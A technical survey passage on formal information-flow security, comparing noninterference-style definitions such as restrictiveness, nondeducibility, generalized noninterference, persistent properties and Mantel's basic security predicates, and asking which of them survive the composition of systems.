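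Restrictiveness is stricter than forward correctability. It implies forward correctability because its input rule covers a high input followed directly by a low one, but the converse fails. Suppose that A does not decide whether to print when it sends "cancel" with nothing pending, and instead enters a state in which it may or may not print. If a message was pending, it enters a state in which it cannot print. The traces are the same as before, so this version is forward correctable. It is not restrictive, because no transition from the empty queue now leads to a state equivalent to "cannot print". An evaluator testing for restrictiveness could therefore pass the original version and fail this one, even though both have the same possible runs.

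Input totality is a further limitation. Brackin and colleagues say that they adopt it as a technical simplification, and that a machine that refuses inputs may still be secure. Their definition does not apply to such a machine. Zakinthinos and Lee defend the assumption because without it, one component might produce an output that the other will not accept, and the connection would fail. They add that a requirement on the interface between the components could replace the assumption, but would make the theorems more complicated.

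*A Comparison of Semantic Models for Noninterference* (van der Meyden and Zhang, 2008) shows that the assumption can be awkward even for simple machines. It begins with machines in which every action immediately returns an output to the user who took it. For these machines, restrictiveness requires only that high actions never change the low-equivalence class, and that equivalent states can respond to any low action with the same output and remain equivalent. For deterministic machines, this is the same as Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference.

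Van der Meyden and Zhang then translate these machines in two ways into process algebra, a formal language for systems that interact through events. In the first translation, a user can read outputs at any time without changing the state. Restrictiveness then coincides with a known process-algebra property, strong bisimulation nondeducibility on compositions. This property requires that, once all further high events are blocked, the low user cannot distinguish the state before any high event from the state after it, either immediately or at any later step.

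In the second translation, each input puts the machine in an intermediate state where it can only deliver its output. It accepts no inputs in that state, so it is not input total, and every translated machine fails McCullough's definition, even those that leak nothing. Van der Meyden and Zhang therefore propose *weak restrictiveness*, which drops input totality and allows extra high outputs before or after any low event. The translated machine satisfies weak restrictiveness exactly when the original machine is restrictive.

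The weaker definition fits the second translation well, but it is not composable. B satisfies it because B may now answer a pending message before accepting "cancel". A also satisfies it, yet the two still leak when connected. The hook-up theorem requires a definition that does not give systems this freedom to produce high outputs before a low input.

These definitions are also hard to work with. Brackin and colleagues found ordinary restrictiveness cumbersome for components that share resources, so they developed separate versions for shared state and for servers and their clients. They include a proof that the shared-state version prevents disclosure, since they thought this was not intuitively clear from the definition. McLean considers restrictiveness needlessly complicated and offers a simpler composable property, separability, instead. But separability excludes systems whose high outputs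 depend on low events, such as the secret audit log that GNI was designed to allow.

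## Definitions that quantify over every environment

Restrictiveness and forward correctability aim for composability by limiting when a system may make corrections. A definition can instead cover the other systems by requiring that the low user learn nothing, no matter what is connected to the system's high side. GNI compares runs with different high inputs but does not account for how those inputs are chosen. In a composite, they may come from a system that reacts to earlier outputs.

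### Secrecy against every strategy

David Sutherland proposed **nondeducibility** in 1986. Van der Meyden and Zhang use a common special case, nondeducibility on inputs. It requires that, for every sequence α of high actions and every view β that the low user could have, the system has a run in which the high user performs exactly α and the low user sees exactly β. For event systems, this is the deducibility security that C and D, the "odd" and "even" pair, each satisfied.

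The definition treats α as fixed in advance. Wittbold and Johnson objected in 1990 that a high user can look at each output before choosing the next input. They described a system that satisfies nondeducibility on inputs but still lets the high user control what the low user sees. Jamroga and Tabatabaei write in *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity* (2016) that high users can use such a channel to signal to low users in a code agreed beforehand.

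Wittbold and Johnson's remedy was **nondeducibility on strategies**. A strategy *s* is a function that takes everything the high user has seen and done so far and returns the next high action, or none. Let *V*(*s*) be the set of low views that can occur when the high user follows *s*. The system is secure if

*V*(*s*) = *V*(*s*′)  for all strategies *s* and *s*′.

The encryption device with the exposed pad fails, since one strategy puts only 0s on the low line and another only 1s.

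The new definition is strictly stronger than nondeducibility on inputs for synchronous machines like Wittbold and Johnson's, where everyone acts at each tick of a shared clock, so the high user always gets a turn. For asynchronous machines, where users act one at a time in any order, van der Meyden and Zhang prove that the two definitions are equivalent. If such a machine satisfies nondeducibility on inputs, every low view is compatible with a high user who does nothing. A run in which the high user has not yet acted is consistent with every strategy, because the chosen action may come later. Every strategy therefore allows every low view.

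In the nine-trace system, the Trojan horse must send *h* before the system prints to make the low user see *x* after the first output *b*. If the system may print first, *y* remains possible, so the system satisfies the asynchronous definition even though the channel is perfect when the system waits. Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang (2014), in *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security*, use synchronous versions of both definitions to capture attacks based on timing, and show that an algorithm can decide each one for any finite-state system.

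Clark and Hunt show in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs* that, for such programs, defining security over user strategies is equivalent to defining it over fixed input streams. Once every user's strategy is fixed, the program has only one possible run, and a fixed stream of inputs would produce the same run.

A component that returns high messages to another is following something like a strategy, so a definition that covers all strategies is more likely to still hold when components are connected. For synchronous machines, the kind that Wittbold and Johnson studied, Jonathan Millen proved in 1990 that connecting machines that satisfy nondeducibility on strategies produces a machine that also satisfies it.

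Systems that satisfy the asynchronous definition can still leak when connected. C and D both satisfy it, since each can print either word with no high input, but they leak when they share events instantaneously. If messages take time, C may send "stop" before it receives a high message that D has already sent. D has then counted a message that C has not, so the words can differ even without an outside message. But if the delay is very short, a strong statistical leak remains, as with A and B.

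Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, model the environment itself as an interactive system and compare two conditions on programs. *Progress-insensitive* noninterference, which practical tools such as Jif and JSFlow enforce, lets secrets affect whether public output continues, but not what it contains. *Progress-sensitive* noninterference rules out both effects. Two programs that satisfy the progress-insensitive condition can form an insecure system under fair parallel composition, in which every component keeps getting turns. The progress-sensitive condition is preserved under parallel composition, with or without fairness.

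### Secrecy beside every high process

Focardi and Gorrieri replaced the strategy with a program. Their **nondeducibility on composition** requires that no high process, placed alongside the system, change what the low user sees. The definition uses process algebra, with this notation:

- *a*.*E* performs the event *a* and then behaves as *E*; 0 does nothing
- *E* + *F* behaves as either *E* or *F*
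- *E* | *F* runs both in parallel and lets them exchange messages
- *E* \ *H* is *E* with its high events blocked, apart from exchanges inside *E*
- τ is an internal step that nobody outside can see

Focardi and Rossi, in *Information Flow Security in Dynamic Contexts*, state the property as

*E* \ *H* ≈ (*E* | *X*) \ *H*  for every high process *X*,

where a high process is one that takes part only in high events and internal steps. On the left, the system has no high partner. On the right, it has *X*. The symbol ≈ stands for **weak bisimulation**: each side can match every step of the other, ignoring internal steps, and both then reach states that are again equivalent.

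This test can detect leaks that a comparison of traces misses. Consider *l*₁.*h*.*l*₂ + *l*₁.*l*₂, where *h* is high and the other events are low. The low user can see *l*₁ and then *l*₂ whether or not anyone supplies *h*. But if no one supplies *h*, the system may take the first branch and get stuck after *l*₁, which never happens when a high process is ready to supply *h*. A low user who finds the system stuck learns that *h* did not happen, so the system fails the test.

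### Why the property must persist

Focardi and Rossi repair this system in two ways:

*P* = *l*₁.*h*.*l*₂ + *l*₁.(τ.*l*₂ + τ.0)

*Q* = *l*₁.(*h*.*l*₂ + *l*₂)

Both *P* and *Q* satisfy nondeducibility on composition. *P*'s second branch can imitate any effect a high process has on the first by supplying or withholding *h*. But once *P* has entered the first branch, it can no longer take the second. The remaining process, *h*.*l*₂, leaks because it performs *l*₂ only after *h*. *Q* postpones its choice, so after *l*₁ it can still perform *l*₂ with or without *h*.

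The **persistent** version of the property must hold in every state the system can reach, so *Q* has it and *P* does not. Focardi and Rossi wanted it for programs that move between computers while running, since a program could otherwise arrive in an insecure state. They prove that the persistent version is equivalent to secrecy in a high environment that may change arbitrarily at any step.

Composition can produce the same effect as such a change. Put *P* beside a small system *K* = *l*₃.*k*.0, which accepts a low event *l*₃ and then sends a high message *k*. *K* is harmless alone, because nothing low happens after *k*. Now attach a high process that waits for *k* and then supplies *h*. Suppose the low user performs *l*₁, waits until the system has settled, checks whether *l*₂ is on offer, performs *l*₃ and checks again:

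| *l*₂ on offer before *l*₃ | *l*₂ on offer after *l*₃ | Possible without the high process? | Possible with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
| no | no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no | yes |

The last row reveals the high process to the low user, so *P* and *K* together fail nondeducibility on composition, although each satisfies it alone. When *P* stood alone, a high process had to decide whether to perform *h* without knowing what the low user had done. *K* passes that information to the high process while *P* is in its insecure state. The attack fails if *Q* replaces *P*, because *l*₂ is available as soon as *l*₁ has happened.

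The stronger property is also easier to check. Focardi and Rossi prove that it holds exactly when, in every reachable state, the low user cannot tell whether the high events are blocked or merely hidden. This test does not refer to high processes and takes time polynomial in the number of states. Automatic checking of the original property was still an open problem when they wrote, even for finite-state systems.

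### Which operations preserve persistence

Parallel composition preserves persistence, and *Information Flow Security and Recursive Systems* extends the result to replication, which runs any number of copies of a process. Choice does not preserve persistence. Both *h*.0 and *l*.0 are secure, but in *h*.0 + *l*.0 a high user can prevent the low event *l* by performing *h*.

Probabilities make the problem worse. *Noninterference Analysis of Irreversible Systems and Reversible Systems* (Esposito, Aldini and Bernardo, 2025) studies systems in which some choices are nondeterministic and others have fixed probabilities. It tests each property under two equivalences, a probabilistic weak bisimulation and a finer *branching* bisimulation that also compares the states a system passes through during internal steps.

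| Operation | Without probabilities (weak) | With probabilities (weak) | With probabilities (branching) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running two systems in parallel | preserved | not preserved | preserved if they synchronise only on low events |
| Blocking chosen events | preserved | preserved | preserved |
| Adding a low event at the start | preserved | preserved | preserved |
| Choosing between two systems | not preserved | not preserved | not preserved |

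The failure in the first row comes from the equivalence. Two processes can be weakly equivalent alone but distinguishable when placed beside a third. Esposito and colleagues build a system that can reach one of these processes by an internal step and the other by a high event. The system passes alone because the low user cannot tell the two processes apart, but it fails when placed beside the third.

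The restriction to low events has a different cause. Suppose two systems can each halt by an internal step or by a high event *h*, and that they must perform *h* together. Performing *h* halts both at once. If they halt by internal steps instead, they pass through a state where only one of them has stopped, which branching bisimulation detects. The restriction disappears under a stronger property, which requires the low view to be the same before and after every high event. This is the property that van der Meyden and Zhang matched with restrictiveness. Plain nondeducibility on composition is not compositional in this setting either.

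*Compositional BD Security* (Bauereiss and Popescu, 2026) gives machine-checked proofs of theorems of this kind for a related property, bounded-deducibility security. The theorems extend the property from components to a system of communicating components. They have been used to verify CoSMeDis, a working distributed social media platform.

### Protocols that no environment can tell from an ideal one

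Cryptographers arrived at a similar idea around 2000 in two frameworks, Ran Canetti's **universal composability** and Birgit Pfitzmann and Michael Waidner's **reactive simulatability**. Both compare a protocol π with an *ideal functionality* *F*, an imaginary trusted party that does the same job perfectly. For private messages, *F* takes a message from the sender, delivers it to the receiver and reveals only its length to the adversary.

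An environment *Z* chooses the inputs, reads the outputs and talks freely with the adversary. It then outputs 0 or 1 as its guess about whether it is dealing with π or *F*. In the ideal case a *simulator* takes the adversary's place and has to invent whatever the adversary would have seen. The protocol π realises *F* if, for every efficient adversary, there is an efficient simulator such that every efficient *Z* satisfies

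|Pr[*Z* outputs 1 with π and the adversary] − Pr[*Z* outputs 1 with *F* and the simulator]| ≤ ε(*n*).

Here *n* is the security parameter, such as the length of a key, and ε is negligible, meaning it eventually shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in *n*.

Suppose the sender and receiver share a random key *k* as long as the message *m*, and the sender transmits *m* ⊕ *k* over a line the adversary can read but not alter. The adversary sees a uniformly random string. The simulator is given only the length of *m*, but it can generate a uniformly random string of that length. *Z* cannot distinguish the two strings even though it chose *m*, so ε is zero.

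The composition theorem concerns a larger protocol that calls *F* up to *c* times. If π realises *F*, we can replace each call with a fresh run of π, and no efficient environment will detect the change. The proof replaces one call at a time, so consecutive versions differ in only one place, where one has *F* and the other has π. Everything else, including the larger protocol, the other calls and *Z*, counts as one environment. The definition covers every environment, so this one can detect the replacement with an advantage of at most ε(*n*). Over all the steps, the advantage is at most *c* · ε(*n*), which is negligible if *c* grows no faster than a polynomial in *n*.

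Corrections cannot go back and forth endlessly under these definitions, because the simulator has to work for all environments. GNI required only that a correction exist for a given sequence of inputs.

The theorem ensures that replacing ideal parts with real ones adds no new leak, but the designer still has to check that the ideal parts keep the secret when they work together. For example, C and D pass the test trivially when taken as ideal functionalities, because every functionality realises itself, yet they still leak when connected.

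### Shared keys and shared setup

The theorem also assumes that each run of π does not share its secret state with anything outside that run. Suppose two runs of the message protocol use the same key *k*. Each run alone is perfectly secure, but the adversary sees both *m*₁ ⊕ *k* and *m*₂ ⊕ *k* and can XOR them to get *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂. If it knows one message, it can then read the other. The proof fails because the big environment has to carry out the second run itself, which requires *k*, and the definition does not give the environment *k*.

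Different protocols can interfere with each other in the same way. Suppose a server proves its identity in one protocol by decrypting challenges with its private key, and in another it receives secrets encrypted under the matching public key. An attacker can intercept an encrypted secret, submit it as a challenge and receive the plaintext.

Sharing public information can be a problem too. Canetti and Marc Fischlin proved in 2001 that two parties with no trusted setup cannot realise even a commitment, the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope. Many protocols therefore rely on a random string that everyone trusts. In their security proofs, the simulator generates this string and keeps secret information about it that lets the simulator open the envelopes. The simulator cannot generate the string if other protocols already use it.

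One remedy is to treat all runs that share a key or a string as a single protocol and prove that protocol secure. Another is to define security so that the environment has direct access to the shared setup. This definition covers any other users of the setup, but it is so demanding that a shared random string alone is no longer enough to build commitments.

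## Which properties survive which connections

Restrictiveness, forward correctability and the persistent properties each needed their own proof of composability. McLean wanted a general theory for working out what properties a combined system has when the systems connected to form it have different properties. Computer scientists already had such a theory for many properties of programs, but it does not cover secrecy.

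### Why the standard theory does not apply

The standard theory rests on a framework by Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider, in which a property is a set of traces. A system has the property if all its traces belong to the set. "Never prints the file before receiving the password" is such a property, because we can check each trace without looking at the others. Such properties survive connection because every trace of a composite, restricted to one component's events, is a trace of that component. If no trace of the component breaks the rule, no trace of the composite does either. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport's Composition Principle extends this reasoning to components that satisfy their properties only when their surroundings behave as specified.

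McLean proves by contradiction that secrecy is not a property of this kind. Let *P* be the requirement that every possible low behaviour can occur together with every possible high behaviour. Suppose there were a set of traces Γ such that a system satisfies *P* exactly when all its traces are in Γ.

1. The system that can perform every trace whatsoever satisfies *P*, so Γ contains every trace.
2. Now keep only the traces in which each high input reappears as a low output one tick later. This smaller system leaks everything, so it does not satisfy *P*.
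3. All its traces are nevertheless in Γ, so it should satisfy *P*, which is a contradiction.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term **hyperproperty** for a requirement on a whole set of traces. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set of trace sets, one for each system that meets the requirement. A limit on the average response time over all runs is another example, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

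The logical form of a hyperproperty determines whether it survives the loss of runs. The two-run test for deterministic systems applies to *all* pairs of runs, so *Hyper Separation Logic (extended version)* (2026) treats noninterference as a ∀∀-hyperproperty ("for all traces, for all traces"). Deleting runs cannot break this requirement because every remaining pair already satisfied it. GNI has the form ∀∀∃, meaning that for all *t*₁ and *t*₂ there exists a *t*₃. A connection may break GNI by removing the required *t*₃ while leaving *t*₁ and *t*₂ in place.

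The same form limits what testing can show. Clarkson and Schneider prove that for possibilistic secrecy properties such as GNI, any finite collection of unfinished runs could have come from a system that satisfies the property, because the runs that seem to be missing might exist. An evaluator therefore cannot show that a component violates GNI just by watching it run. The evaluator must also know which runs are impossible, and can learn that only from the design.

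### Splicing two runs into a third

McLean noticed that, like GNI, several other properties require a system to have, for any two of its traces, a trace that combines parts of both. He defines a **selective interleaving function** as a function that takes two traces and returns a third. The function's **type** specifies, for each channel, whether its contents come from the first trace, come from the second, or are free. A system is closed under a type if, for any two of its traces, some function of that type returns a trace of the system.

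Four properties fit this scheme:

| Property | High inputs | High outputs | Low inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | from the first trace | from the first trace | from the second trace |
| Noninference | none | none | from the second trace |
| GNI | from the first trace | free | from the second trace |
| Generalized noninference | none | free | from the second trace |

**Separability** requires every high behaviour to be compatible with every low behaviour, as if the two users had separate machines. **Noninference**, which Colin O'Halloran introduced in 1990, requires that deleting all the high events from any trace of the system leave another possible trace. In McLean's terms, it is separability with the first trace fixed as the silent one, in which nothing happens. **Generalized noninference** is GNI with the first trace fixed in the same way.

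The table also shows how the properties compare in strength. A property is weaker if it leaves the high outputs free instead of fixing them. It is also weaker if it has to hold only when the first trace is the silent one, rather than for any first trace, provided that silence is a possible run. Separability therefore implies the other three, and all of them imply generalized noninference.

Neither GNI nor noninference implies the other. The secret audit log satisfies GNI but fails noninference if the system cannot leave out the log entries. Conversely, suppose a system prints 0 or 1 when the high user is silent and always prints 0 when the high user sends something. It satisfies noninference, because it could have printed the same output with no high events. It fails GNI, because a low user who sees a 1 knows that the high user was silent. Noninference and its generalized form ensure only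 that the low user can never be certain that a high input occurred. A Trojan horse can still send a message, because the low user can sometimes be certain that no high input occurred.

### Connections without feedback

All four properties survive product. McLean proved that a product is closed under a combined type exactly when each component is closed under its own part of that type. The components share no events, so we can splice each component's runs separately and combine the results.

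In a cascade, the two spliced runs also have to match on the link. McLean's example is an adder followed by a multiplier. Each passes the low number through unchanged. On the high side, the first adds the low number to its high input, and the second multiplies its high input by the low number, so the cascade turns a high input *h* and a low input *l* into the high output (*h* + *l*) × *l*. Take two of its runs and splice them:

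| | High input | Low number | Adder sends | Final high output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Second run | 7 | 5 | 12 | 60 |
| Run that GNI requires | 3 | 5 | 8 | 40 |

The adder now sends 8, which it did not send in either original run. The multiplier can accept any high number without changing its low output, so the required run exists and the cascade satisfies GNI. The cascade fails separability because that would require a run with high input 3, low number 5 and final high output 10, and no such run exists.

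In the two strongest cases, separability and noninference, the second system doesn't have to adjust to the first system's high output. Under separability, both sides take the high messages on the link from the first run, where they already matched. Noninference removes those messages from both sides. GNI leaves the first system's high output free, so the second system has to handle whatever high input arrives. It can do so because GNI lets it combine any high inputs it accepts with the required low events.

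Generalized noninference gives no such guarantee, since it says only that the second system could have shown the same low events with *no* high input. McLean's 1994 paper nevertheless lists it as surviving cascade. Zakinthinos and Lee point out that it does not, and trace the error to a hidden assumption about which traces the functions may take as arguments. By their account, McLean (1996), in *A general theory of composition for a class of “possibilistic” properties*, put it right. A small pair of systems shows the failure:

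- The first has no low events. In each cycle it sends the high message "busy" if it received a high input and "idle" if it did not.
- The second prints *x* or *y*, as it likes, when it receives no high message. It always prints *x* after "busy" and *y* after "idle".

Both systems satisfy generalized noninference, but the second is secure only when the system connected to it sends no messages. Once we connect them, the first sends the second a message in every cycle, and the low user reads *x* when the high user is active and *y* otherwise.

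Suppose now that the first system sends its messages only in cycles where a low input switches it on, and that the second may also print nothing when it receives no message. Complete silence is then a possible run of the cascade, but the leak remains whenever the low user switches the first system on. The first system satisfies GNI and the second satisfies noninference, yet the cascade lacks even generalized noninference. The order of the systems therefore matters, although McLean's original list allowed GNI and generalized noninference in either order. If complete silence is possible, his theorems and these counterexamples together settle every combination:

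| First system | Second system | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any of the four | The second system's property |
| Noninference | Separability or noninference | Noninference |
| Noninference | GNI or generalized noninference | Generalized noninference |
| GNI | Separability or GNI | GNI |
| Generalized noninference | Separability or GNI | Generalized noninference |
| GNI or generalized noninference | Noninference or generalized noninference | None of the four, in general |

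McLean observed that a property seems to survive a cascade with itself or with any stronger property. The last row contradicts this, since noninference is stronger than generalized noninference, but the cascade can lose generalized noninference when the noninference system comes second. Mantel later re-proved the main positive results by a different method, which also explains why they hold in one order and not the other.

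### Why feedback resists

The results for two systems with the same property are:

| Both systems satisfy | Product | Cascade | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | survives | survives | survives |
| Noninference | survives | survives | survives |
| GNI | survives | survives | can fail |
| Generalized noninference | survives | can fail | can fail |

Separability survives feedback for the same reason that it survives a cascade. Given two runs of the composite, each component can combine its high events from the first with its low events from the second. The high messages agreed in both directions in the first run, and the low messages did so in the second, so the components' combined runs agree on all messages. McLean's theorem for feedback requires the type of each system's outputs to equal the type of the other's inputs, with no channel left free. If one system satisfies separability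 and the other noninference, the composite satisfies noninference, again provided that silence is possible.

GNI does not constrain the high outputs, so the theorem does not apply. McLean tries to extend the cascade proof by repairing the two runs in turn but, as in McCullough's example, the runs can agree up to any chosen time without agreeing forever.

For example, one system might print 1 at every tick, while another prints 1 for any finite number of ticks and then switches to 0. For any time *i*, the second system has a run that matches the first up to *i*, but no run that matches it at every tick. McLean could force an immediate match by assuming that the messages on the return link always come from the second trace. But the proof would then yield only a function that returns the second trace unchanged, and every system is closed under that function.

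Some GNI systems still satisfy GNI when connected with feedback. McLean describes one that echoes its low input and answers any high input with a random high output. It still satisfies GNI when connected to a copy of itself, because a random output can take whatever value the repair requires. Showing this requires looking inside the components. Zakinthinos and Lee (1996), in *How and why feedback composition fails*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for GNI components to form a GNI system. They also sharpen their earlier result that GNI is preserved without feedback, by proving that only feedback between two components can break it. An earlier paper by Zakinthinos and Lee gives a way to build feedback that preserves GNI.

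For designers who need feedback, McLean considers separability less restrictive than it looks, because they can let high users read the low channels directly.

Even separability can fail when we merge two systems into one that may behave as either. Suppose the first system can send the high output *a* and print the low output 0, in any order, and the second can do the same with *b* and 1. Each is separable, but in the merged system, a low user who sees 0 knows that *b* has not occurred. Merging removes no runs, but McLean explains that it creates new pairs of runs to splice without adding all the spliced runs that separability requires.

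### All the runs behind one observation

Zakinthinos and Lee start from the low observer's collection of matching traces instead of from pairs of traces. For a trace τ, they call this collection the **low-level equivalent set**:

*LLES*(τ) = { *s* ∈ *T* : *s*|*L* = τ|*L* }.

They define a security property as a requirement on each of these sets, which says what traces a set must contain. The nine-trace system described earlier, with high outputs *a* and *b* and high input *h*, has three such sets:

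| Low user sees | Traces in the set |
|---|---|
| nothing | the empty trace, *a*, *b*, *ah*, *bh* |
| *x* | *ax*, *bhx* |
| *y* | *by*, *ahy* |

Generalized noninference requires each set to contain a trace with no high inputs, and all three do. Noninference requires each set to contain a trace with no high events at all. The second and third sets have no such trace, so the system fails noninference.

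Zakinthinos and Lee then look for a property that is as strict as secrecy requires but no stricter. They consider separability too strict because it forbids low events from influencing high ones, even though a low user learns nothing new from the effects of their own actions. Their **perfect security property** relaxes it. For a system with trace set *T*, it consists of two rules:

1. If τ is a trace, then so is τ|*L*.
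2. Let *s* contain no high events, and let *a* be a high event. If *ps* and *pa* are traces, then so is *pas*.

The second rule says that whenever a high event can happen, it can happen without disturbing the low events that follow. Whether it can happen may depend on everything in *p*, including the low events. For example, a journal might record each low event *l* by a high output *e*, at any time after *l*. Its traces are the sequences in which the number of *e*'s never exceeds the number of *l*'s so far. Separability requires *el* to be a trace, because *e* and *l* both occur in some run and must be possible in any order. The perfect security property does not require *el* to be a trace, because *e* cannot come first, and the journal satisfies both rules.

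The property is composable under general hook-up. To prove this, let the components have event sets *E*₁ and *E*₂, and write *p*₁ for *p*|*E*₁ and *s*₁ for *s*|*E*₁.

The composite satisfies rule 1. If τ is a trace of the composite, its restriction to *E*₁ is a trace of the first component. By rule 1 for that component, the low events of this restriction also form a trace of the first component. The same holds for the second component, so τ|*L* is a trace of the composite.

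To show that the composite satisfies rule 2, suppose that *ps* and *pa* are traces of the composite and *s* contains no high events. If *a* belongs to the first component, then *p*₁*s*₁ and *p*₁*a* are traces of that component, so by rule 2 *p*₁*as*₁ is too. If *a* does not belong to it, the restriction of *pas* to *E*₁ is *p*₁*s*₁, which is already a trace. The same argument applies to the second component, so *pas* is a trace of the composite.

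In the proof for forward correctability, corrections had to pass back and forth between the components. Here the second rule requires *pas* itself to be a trace, with nothing else changed, so neither component needs a correction that could disturb the other.

The drawback of the perfect security property is that it excludes systems that rely on corrections, even harmless ones. McCullough's system A can carry a "cancel" through and report an empty queue, but it can't do so directly after receiving a high message at the start, because it has to answer that message first. A therefore fails the perfect security property, although it is restrictive and forward correctable. Every input-total system with the perfect security property is also forward correctable, because the property's rules let us delete all later high outputs and then insert or delete a high input without changing the low events.

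### Is it the weakest property with no flow?

Zakinthinos and Lee make the stronger claim that the perfect security property is the weakest property that lets no information flow from high users to low users. If this were true, every system without the property would leak. They argue that a system without it must have a *p*, *s* and *a* for which *ps* and *pa* are traces but *pas* is not. A low user who sees the low events of *ps* can then conclude that if *p* happened, *a* did not happen next, which tells them something about high activity.

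This argument leaves out systems that fail only the first rule. One example is a stricter version of the journal, which has to record each low event before the next one occurs, and whose low events are outputs that the system produces by itself. Its traces are the initial parts of *lelele*…, which do not include *ll*, so it fails the first rule, but it passes the second. Yet the system has no inputs, so there is no high user whose behaviour could leak. The low user can deduce that *e* occurred between two *l*'s, but only because the system always does the same thing.

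Zakinthinos and Lee use a journal of low events as an example of a secure system that noninference wrongly rejects. But the first rule of the perfect security property is noninference, so any journal that fails noninference also fails the perfect security property.

The argument also has a gap when the second rule fails. Even if *s* cannot come directly after *pa*, *a* may still have happened, because another high event might come between *a* and *s*. For example, when A reports an empty queue, the low user can rule out an unanswered high message but not an answered one. Whether this counts as a flow depends on whether A's answers are themselves secret or matter only for what they reveal about the high user's inputs.

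Elsewhere, Zakinthinos and Lee dismiss deductions about high outputs that depend on low events, because the low user caused those outputs. The same reasoning should apply to the strict journal. Their composability theorem still holds, and the property is a safe choice for systems that can satisfy it, but a system that fails it does not necessarily leak information.

### What the two frameworks cannot express

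Zakinthinos and Lee criticise McLean's framework for being unable to express the perfect security property. Selective interleaving functions would have to treat a high output differently depending on whether it depends on low events, but a type assigns one rule to the whole channel. With one high user and one low user, there are four channels and three choices for each, so there are only 3⁴ = 81 types. Halpern and Petride (2018) work through them in *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions* and prove that none expresses nondeducibility on strategies.

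No type in McLean's framework expresses double GNI either. Double GNI requires that high inputs do not affect low activity and that low inputs do not affect high activity, and the framework has a type for each requirement but not for both together. A designer who wants both secrecy and protection from low-level interference therefore needs something beyond the framework. Mantel adds that the framework cannot express restrictiveness, forward correctability or McCullough's original form of GNI, because these depend on where in a trace a correction occurs. McLean's theorems therefore do not cover most of the composable properties that others had found.

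The restriction to types causes these problems. Halpern and Petride show that if we allow any function from pairs of traces to traces, a single one captures the perfect security property:

- If the first trace is βα, where α has no high events, and the second is β*e*, where *e* is a high event, return β*e*α.
- Otherwise return the low events of the first trace.

A system is closed under this function exactly when it satisfies both rules. Zakinthinos and Lee's objection is therefore wrong about selective interleaving functions in general, though Halpern and Petride believe it is right about types. Arbitrary functions can express every security property if the set of possible traces is countable. But the general construction requires knowing in advance which systems satisfy the property, so it can't be used to find out. It also lacks the simple matching of types that McLean's composition theorems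 depend on.

Halpern and Petride are equally critical of Zakinthinos and Lee's definition of a security property, for which they see no independent motivation. They show that joining two security properties with "or" can produce a requirement that doesn't fit the definition. For example, a requirement might be that either every run shows the low user 0 or every run shows 1. Each half is a condition on individual low-level equivalent sets, but the whole is not. A system with both kinds of run violates the requirement, even though each of its low-level equivalent sets would satisfy it if that set were the whole system.

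By the same reasoning, a strict reading of the definition excludes separability, one of Zakinthinos and Lee's own examples. In the merged system with *a* and 0 or *b* and 1, every low-level equivalent set also occurs in some separable system, so no test applied to the sets one at a time can detect that the merged system is not separable. Their formulas for separability and the perfect security property avoid the problem only by referring to the system's full set of traces, which their general definition does not allow.

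Mantel's framework builds properties from simple closure conditions. Halpern and Petride consider it perhaps the best-developed approach of this kind, but they are unsure whether closure conditions are the right foundation.

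## Mantel's basic security predicates

*Possibilistic Definitions of Security* (Mantel, 2000) introduced the Modular Assembly Kit for Security Properties (MAKS), and later work builds on the version in *A uniform framework for the formal specification and verification of information flow* (Mantel, 2003). A property in MAKS combines a *view*, which specifies what an observer can see and what must stay secret, with one or more **basic security predicates**. Each predicate is a simple closure condition that specifies which traces the system must have. Most of the properties discussed so far are different selections from the same few predicates, so a composition theorem for one predicate helps with every property that contains it.

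### Views

A **view** divides a system's events into three disjoint sets:

- *V*, the visible events, which the observer sees
- *C*, the confidential events, which the observer does not see and must not be able to deduce
- *N*, the events that are neither visible nor confidential

Corrections may change only events in *N*. The division into high and low has no separate place for these events, although GNI needs one for the high outputs that it lets change freely. Two views are enough for the properties in this section:

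| View | *V* | *N* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-high | low events | nothing | all high events |
| High-input | low events | high outputs and internal high events | high inputs |

A designer can also choose *C* by how sensitive the data is. The key generator that copies every key to a low channel satisfies GNI because its keys are not inputs. If the designer puts key delivery in *C*, the generator fails even the simplest predicate below, because it never copies a key to the low channel without delivering it.

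### The six predicates

In the following formulas, *s* is a confidential event, *v* is a visible event, and α contains no confidential events. The sequence α′ must have the same visible events as α and no confidential events, so the two can differ only in their events from *N*.

- **R (removal).** For every trace τ there is a trace τ′ with τ′|*V* = τ|*V* and τ′|*C* empty. The observer can never be certain that anything confidential happened.
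- **BSD (backwards-strict deletion).** If β*s*α is a trace, then so is βα′ for some α′. A confidential event must not make a new observation possible. "Backwards-strict" means that β, the part before the change, stays as it was.
- **BSI (backwards-strict insertion).** If βα is a trace, then so is β*s*α′ for some α′. A confidential event must not rule out an observation that was possible without it.
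- **BSIA (backwards-strict insertion of admissible events).** This is BSI restricted to events *s* that are *admissible* after β. The definition depends on a chosen set of events ρ: *s* is admissible if there is a trace γ*s* with γ|ρ = β|ρ.
- **FCD (forward-correctable deletion).** If β*sv*α is a trace, then so is βδ*v*α′ for some δ and α′. Deleting a confidential event just before a visible one must leave the visible one possible, with few corrections in between.
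- **FCI (forward-correctable insertion).** If β*v*α is a trace, then so is β*s*δ*v*α′ for some δ and α′. This is the same requirement for insertions.

FCD and FCI take three further sets, ∇, Δ and Υ, as parameters. They apply only when *v* is in ∇ and *s* is in Υ, and δ may contain only events in both *N* and Δ. If Δ is empty, no event may come between the change and *v*.

BSIA is needed because BSI is too demanding for outputs. If α is empty, BSI implies that *s* can follow any trace. That is reasonable if *s* is an input, but no useful system can produce every high output at every moment.

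McCullough's system A illustrates each predicate. As before, *h* is a high message to A, *r*₁ is A's answer, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are "cancel" arriving and leaving, and *n*₁ is the report "nothing to cancel". The examples use the high-input view, except the one for BSIA, which uses the all-high view with ρ = *C*.

| Predicate | Trace | Change | Trace after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
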